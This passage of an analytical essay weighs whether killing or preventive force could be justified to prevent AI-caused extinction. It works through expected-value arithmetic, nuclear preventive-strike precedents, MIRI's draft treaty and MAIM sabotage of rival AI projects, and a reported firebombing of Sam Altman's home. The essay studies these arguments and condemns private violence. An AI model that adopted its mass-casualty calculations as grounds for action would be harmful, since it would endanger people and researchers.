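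How certain extinction must be depends on the act. The one in the table kills a billion people and works half the time. If we count only people now alive and treat killing as no worse than letting die, the act is worth doing when the chance of extinction is above about 22%. The worried experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project ended at 20%, and their figure covered other existential catastrophes as well as extinction. So even people who are very worried about AI would narrowly reject the act by this calculation. If killing is five times as bad as letting die, even certainty that AI would cause extinction wouldn't justify the act, because it works only half the time.

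Anyone who counts 10^16 future lives has the opposite problem, since almost any chance of extinction seems enough to justify mass death. Truthdig retells an example from the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström. The CIA tells the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. With 10^16 future lives at stake, stopping him saves ten billion lives on average, so the president may conclude that he should kill all of Germany's roughly 84 million people. If only living people counted, stopping the lunatic would save about 8,200 lives on average, and nobody would consider the attack.

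Yudkowsky gave this problem its usual name, "Pascal's mugging", in a 2007 story. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. However unlikely the threat is, the stranger can name a number big enough to outweigh the doubt. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that the reasoning had gone wrong, and he didn't think anyone should pay.

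Torres calls the German example "eerily similar" to what Yudkowsky advocates. It is less similar than Torres suggests, because Yudkowsky thinks disaster is close to certain and his case doesn't rely on a one-in-a-million chance. The example is a much better objection to people who think AI will probably be fine but would accept a billion deaths because the future is so large.

Their one defence is that a nuclear assault on Germany would surely have more than a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a war that ended humanity, so even on Bostrom's figures the president shouldn't order it. That conclusion is right, but the reason for it is poor, because if the president could somehow be sure of containing the war, then by the same calculation he should kill everyone in Germany.

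### How much people not yet born should count

In 2013 Bostrom also considered a future in which computers run human minds throughout space, and put the number of possible lives at 10^52 or more. Compared with that number, anything that happens to 8.2 billion people is negligible. Torres, who used to defend longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh very heavily in what people do now, thinks this makes longtermism dangerous. If believers expect a future of near-infinite value and hold a morality that adds up benefits, they can excuse anything that brings that future closer. Torres describes the arithmetic fairly, but it doesn't show that future people should count for nothing, and in 2026 Bostrom himself showed what follows from that assumption.

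In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, considering only the interests of people who already exist. He supposes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. At the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, people would live about another 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a chance x of killing everyone at once, people would live another (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 if x is below about 97%.

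Nearly all of that result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest risk worth taking would be 33%. Bostrom compares the choice to heart surgery, which may kill the patient today but is the only way to live much longer. He also calculates how long humanity should wait for AI to become safer, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon, while 170,000 people a day die of other causes. The answer is usually less than ten years. But if the risk is extremely high and research barely reduces it, which is roughly how Yudkowsky sees the situation, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch.

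Zvi, in *AI #156 Part 2*, objected that a view like this would accept the end of all births in exchange for one extra second of life for everyone alive. He also reported that most people asked what risk they would take chose less than 1%. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have bet everything on faint hopes of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

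Bostrom replied that he would defend the person-affecting view only as one consideration among several, not as the correct view. In his preface to the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had also planned to analyse the question from the standpoint of all possible future people, but left that out to save space. This answers the charge that he recommends a 97% gamble. But the published half of the analysis gives exact figures for how long to wait, and readers can easily mistake it for the full analysis.

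Yudkowsky responded that anyone desperate for immortality should have their body frozen for later revival rather than take a 96% chance of killing the planet. He asked how selfish a person would have to be to gamble with the lives of their neighbours' children. Bostrom's model counts those children, since they are already alive, and even a child with 75 years left would gain on average at any risk below about 95%. Yudkowsky's stronger objection is that nobody may stake other people's lives on a calculation they never agreed to. Critics say the same about his tweet. His defence has to be that the children will die anyway without drastic action, which again depends on how sure he can be of that.

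Most people's values probably lie somewhere between those in Bostrom's two papers. They want their grandchildren to exist and the things they care about to outlast them, but they wouldn't kill a billion people for a one-in-ten-million improvement in the odds. Häggström, who was uneasy about the 2013 arithmetic, also finds the 2026 paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances. If someone in between thinks extinction is ten times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, an act that kills a billion people has to cut the risk by at least 1.2 percentage points. It easily does so if the danger has a 10% chance of being real and the act has a 50% chance of working, but it falls far short if the danger's chance of being real is the sceptics' 0.12%. Limiting the badness of extinction in this way would rule out the president's bombing of Germany, but it still makes mass killing look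 acceptable at probabilities that many AI researchers take seriously, unless killing is also much worse than letting die.

The higher the risk from AI, the less the case for accepting mass death depends on future people. Suppose, using Bostrom's figure, that people alive today would live another 1,400 years on average if superintelligence went well. An act that killed a billion of them and stopped superintelligence for good would leave them about 35 years on average, counting those killed at once. If AI has a 99% chance of killing everyone, going ahead gives them only 14 years, so even a view that ignores future generations and hopes for enormously long lives favours the act. If the chance is 90%, going ahead gives them 140 years, and by the same standard the act is a disaster. The two options are equal when the chance is about 97.5%.

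## Cases of preventive force and political violence

Whether anyone could justify killing to prevent extinction depends partly on whether the killing would prevent it. Since 1945 governments have several times considered attacking a country to keep it from getting nuclear weapons, and have sometimes done so. These cases are the closest precedents for a strike on a data centre. There is also a case of private violence, in which a man who feared extinction by AI allegedly tried to kill Sam Altman in April 2026.

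### Calls for war against the Soviet Union

Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and some people wanted it to act before the Soviet Union caught up. The best known was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says he proposed preventive nuclear strikes, but he mostly proposed threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He expected it to give in, but was prepared for war if it didn't. In 1948 he described three possible futures, of which he preferred the first: a war while only America had the bomb, a much worse war once both sides had it, or submission to Moscow.

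The mathematician John von Neumann thought war with the Soviet Union was coming anyway and saw no point in waiting. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the country should be willing to start a war for the sake of peace. The Truman administration disowned the speech, and the air force suspended a general who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week. Eisenhower's government considered preventive war again and rejected it in 1954.

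There were practical as well as moral reasons to refuse. A 1949 study for the American military estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut industrial output by 30–40%, but would not defeat the country or keep its army out of Western Europe. To stop Soviet scientists from starting again, the Americans would have had to occupy the country or keep bombing it.

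Russell's list did not include the actual outcome, a standoff of about 40 years that ended without a nuclear war. This is evidence against the view that war was nearly certain. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding war from 1949 to 1991 would have been only about 1%. But at 2% a year it would have been 43%, so the outcome is consistent with a large risk and some luck. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 suggests that luck played a part.

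The argument for preventive war against the Soviet Union resembles Yudkowsky's. In both, time is running out and the later danger will be far worse, so people should accept a smaller disaster now. But preventive war meant bombing cities, while an airstrike on a data centre might kill very few people. Nuclear weapons also do nothing until someone decides to use them, and Soviet leaders could be deterred because they wanted to live. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would act by itself and that no threat would deter it. If he is right, the peaceful end of the Cold War is poor evidence about what would happen after someone built a superintelligence. It is better evidence that very clever people can fail to foresee what is about to happen.

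### Israel's strike on Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli jets destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied to Iraq. Israel feared that Saddam Hussein would use it to make plutonium for bombs. It attacked before the reactor began operating, because bombing a working reactor could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The raid achieved its planners' aim and killed eleven people.

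According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses new Iraqi sources, the attack on Osirak set off a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later the country was close to being able to build a bomb. Saddam had committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme ended only after Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war of 1991.

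Whether the strike helped depends on what Iraq would have done without it. Defenders can say that the reactor might have given Saddam a bomb before he invaded Kuwait. Sceptics reply that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if Iraq had tried. If the sceptics are right, the strike replaced a danger that inspectors could see with a hidden one.

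Like Osirak, a large data centre is expensive, easy to spot and full of equipment from a few foreign suppliers. An attacker has to strike early, because the owners can copy a finished model to another building. The researchers would also keep their knowledge after a strike, as Iraq's did.

Rebuilding after a strike would be harder than it was for Iraq, at least at first. Iraq switched to enriching uranium with equipment it could largely make itself, while hardly any country can make advanced AI chips. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today will need about two chips after ten years, which is how long Iraq took to get close to a bomb. A strike would therefore bring lasting safety only if research stopped too.

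The motives also differ. A nuclear bomb would have made Saddam more powerful, whereas on Yudkowsky's view a government that builds superintelligence dies with everyone else. Other governments might persuade it of that. Bombing its data centre could instead convince it that its enemies think the technology is worth a war.

### What six cases can show

| Country | Did anyone attack the programme? | What happened next |
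|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No | It tested a bomb in 1949, and no nuclear war followed |
| China, early 1960s | No, though the United States considered it | It tested a bomb in 1964 and has never used one in war |
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes | It began a larger secret programme |
| North Korea, 1994 | No, though the United States considered it | It made a deal, later left the non-proliferation treaty and tested a bomb in 2006 |
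| Libya, 2003 | No | It gave up its programme |
| Syria, 2007 | Yes | Nobody has found evidence that it rebuilt its reactor, and civil war began in 2011 |

A few cases are enough to show that strikes don't always work and that waiting isn't always fatal. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* warns that even a successful strike may only interrupt a nuclear programme, while driving it underground and giving the attacker a false sense of security.

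Six cases can't show how often strikes work. Wars in both Iraq and Syria make it hard to isolate the effects of the strikes there, and governments don't choose their targets at random. Attacks on nuclear facilities are also relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Israel bombed two countries that couldn't retaliate with nuclear weapons. The record is therefore weakest for nuclear-armed countries, which matter most here because the countries most likely to build superintelligence include the United States and China.

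*The Begin Doctrine*, an analysis from Israel's INSS, lists sanctions and all-out war among the risks of a preventive strike. It adds that less drastic solutions may turn up in time, as they did in Libya. A very fast AI takeoff might leave no time for such solutions to emerge.

### Force in MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty, which would let its members use force. If there were credible evidence that any government or group was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its site. Except in emergencies, the member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to publish its purpose, its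 targets and its conditions for stopping, and it couldn't use the attack to take territory or replace a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

These rules would also apply to countries that never signed and to those that leave. A country that leaves would have to give up its large chip clusters during its one-year notice period, and members could still attack it afterwards. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar treaties often leave such threats unstated, but they make theirs explicit because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse harder.

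The legal basis is weaker than the draft suggests. The draft relies on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but Israel also claimed self-defence for its raid on Osirak, and the Security Council unanimously condemned it. Published rules also wouldn't necessarily make it lawful to strike a country that never signed.

One member could strike by itself, and the treaty's executive council would review the attack for compliance. This brings back part of the unilateralist's curse, because the most alarmed country wouldn't need anyone's agreement. The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China, and seems unlikely to punish either. The evidence for a strike could also be wrong, as it was in 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded Iraq after insisting that it had banned weapons, and then found no active programme to make them.

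A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that other members will wait for a ruling before they attack. It should be when a training run takes months. But if foom were possible within days, every suspicion could look like an emergency, and the safeguards would be least likely to restrain governments when they were most frightened.

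### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence that doesn't need a treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it loses control of the AI or uses it to dominate them. The rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the project by corrupting its training runs or, at the extreme, bombing its data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter states from trying to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers.

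MAIM is only loosely comparable to nuclear deterrence. Deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, and a missile launch is fairly easy to recognize. Under MAIM, a state would attack first, based on its own judgement that someone else's research had gone too far.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that security at AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing the technology, but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers the case where projects become very hard to hack. States could then threaten one another only with missiles, and using them could lead to nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend agreed steps of escalation, more openness about data centres, and building them far from cities. Those measures would help, but a state that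 expects an attack has a strong reason to hide its next project, as Iraq did.

Governments can predict and avoid announced enforcement, but the victim of secret sabotage may not know who did it or what would make it stop. But secrecy can sometimes prevent escalation. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges without starting a war. MIRI's draft doesn't rule out secret operations, because it lets an attacker delay its public statement for security reasons.

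A private group acting in secret is in a worse position than a state because it can't offer trade, inspections or protection in return for stopping, and nobody outside it can check its evidence before it acts. This is true of one man with a firebomb, and it would also be true of a company planning a pivotal act.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set fire to an outside gate. OpenAI said nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman's home attacked with Molotov Cocktail*. About an hour later, police detained a 20-year-old Texan, Daniel Moreno-Gama, at OpenAI's headquarters three miles away. Authorities say he had threatened to burn the building down, AP reported.

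Prosecutors allege that he travelled from Texas intending to kill Altman. Police found kerosene, lighters and a document opposing AI, according to Fox LA's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO’s home*. The Justice Department says the document called for crimes against AI executives and investors and included a section on "our impending extinction", as Henrys reports in *Man charged with attempted murder after Molotov cocktail thrown at home*. By June, police were also investigating whether he had help, according to Maxwell's *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026).

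On 5 May Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, Newsday (2026) reported. He also faces federal charges. His lawyer accuses prosecutors of turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder case, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident. The judge then set a preliminary hearing for 19 August to determine whether there is enough evidence for a trial, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). At that stage prosecutors hadn't proved any of the allegations in court.

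Moreno-Gama had been active two years earlier in an online forum run by PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute, another group critical of AI, condemned the violence. Liron Shapira, a PauseAI member and podcaster, said that Moreno-Gama had posted about 30 messages. As Shapira remembered it, when Moreno-Gama hinted in some of them at taking matters into his own hands, other members told him firmly that this was not what they did.

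Some critics blamed Yudkowsky. Steven Balik, a short seller, told Shapira that Yudkowsky was calling for bombing. In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen had similarly treated Yudkowsky's TIME article as a call for violence. Shapira answered that Yudkowsky was writing about how governments should enforce a treaty, and that a treaty needs some way to deal with countries that break it.

Shapira is right that the article doesn't tell individuals to attack anyone. Telling people they are all about to die still plausibly makes violence more likely, but one case can't establish this, especially when the defence blames psychosis. Yudkowsky is also far from the only person giving such warnings. *On AI Doom* points out that the suspect's beliefs were close to those of many leading figures in AI. In 2015 Altman himself said AI would probably lead to the end of the world.

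Even a very peaceful movement may produce an attacker once it is large enough. If a million people accept the argument and each has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding to kill for it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. This risk is a poor reason to suppress a warning that might be true, but people who give the warning have good reason to be careful about how certain they sound, to avoid treating individual researchers as murderers, and to condemn violence before it happens.

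### Private violence and state force

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky rejects attacks by individuals. His practical reason is that they would not prevent extinction. Companies in several countries are trying to build superintelligence, so killing one executive would not stop the other companies, and it could turn the public against the people calling for a ban.

The few relevant cases support him. The April attack damaged a gate, and OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than five months later. Between 1978 and 1995, Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 in a campaign against modern technology. He got newspapers to print his manifesto, but he didn't stop technological development.

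People can consistently oppose private violence and support force by the state. Most of us want the police to stop a neighbour who is building a bomb, but don't want another neighbour to burn his house down. The police have to follow public rules, a court can overrule them, and the suspect can surrender. Yudkowsky relies on the same distinction, which works well for a country that has signed a treaty and then broken it, but less well for one that never signed.

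His present view is harder to reconcile with some of his earlier ones. He once said that he would probably have bombed the Wuhan laboratory if he could have done it secretly. In *AGI Ruin* he wanted whichever project built AGI first to stop all the others, which would have been private force on a very large scale. Someone who takes those statements seriously could conclude that he objects to lone attackers mainly because they fail.

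The practical objection that such attacks don't work also depends on circumstances. A reader who thinks extinction is certain and no treaty is coming might persuade himself that his own attack would be the exception. A moral rule against murder applies whether or not an attack would work, so campaign groups have good reason to condemn these attacks as wrong as well as useless.
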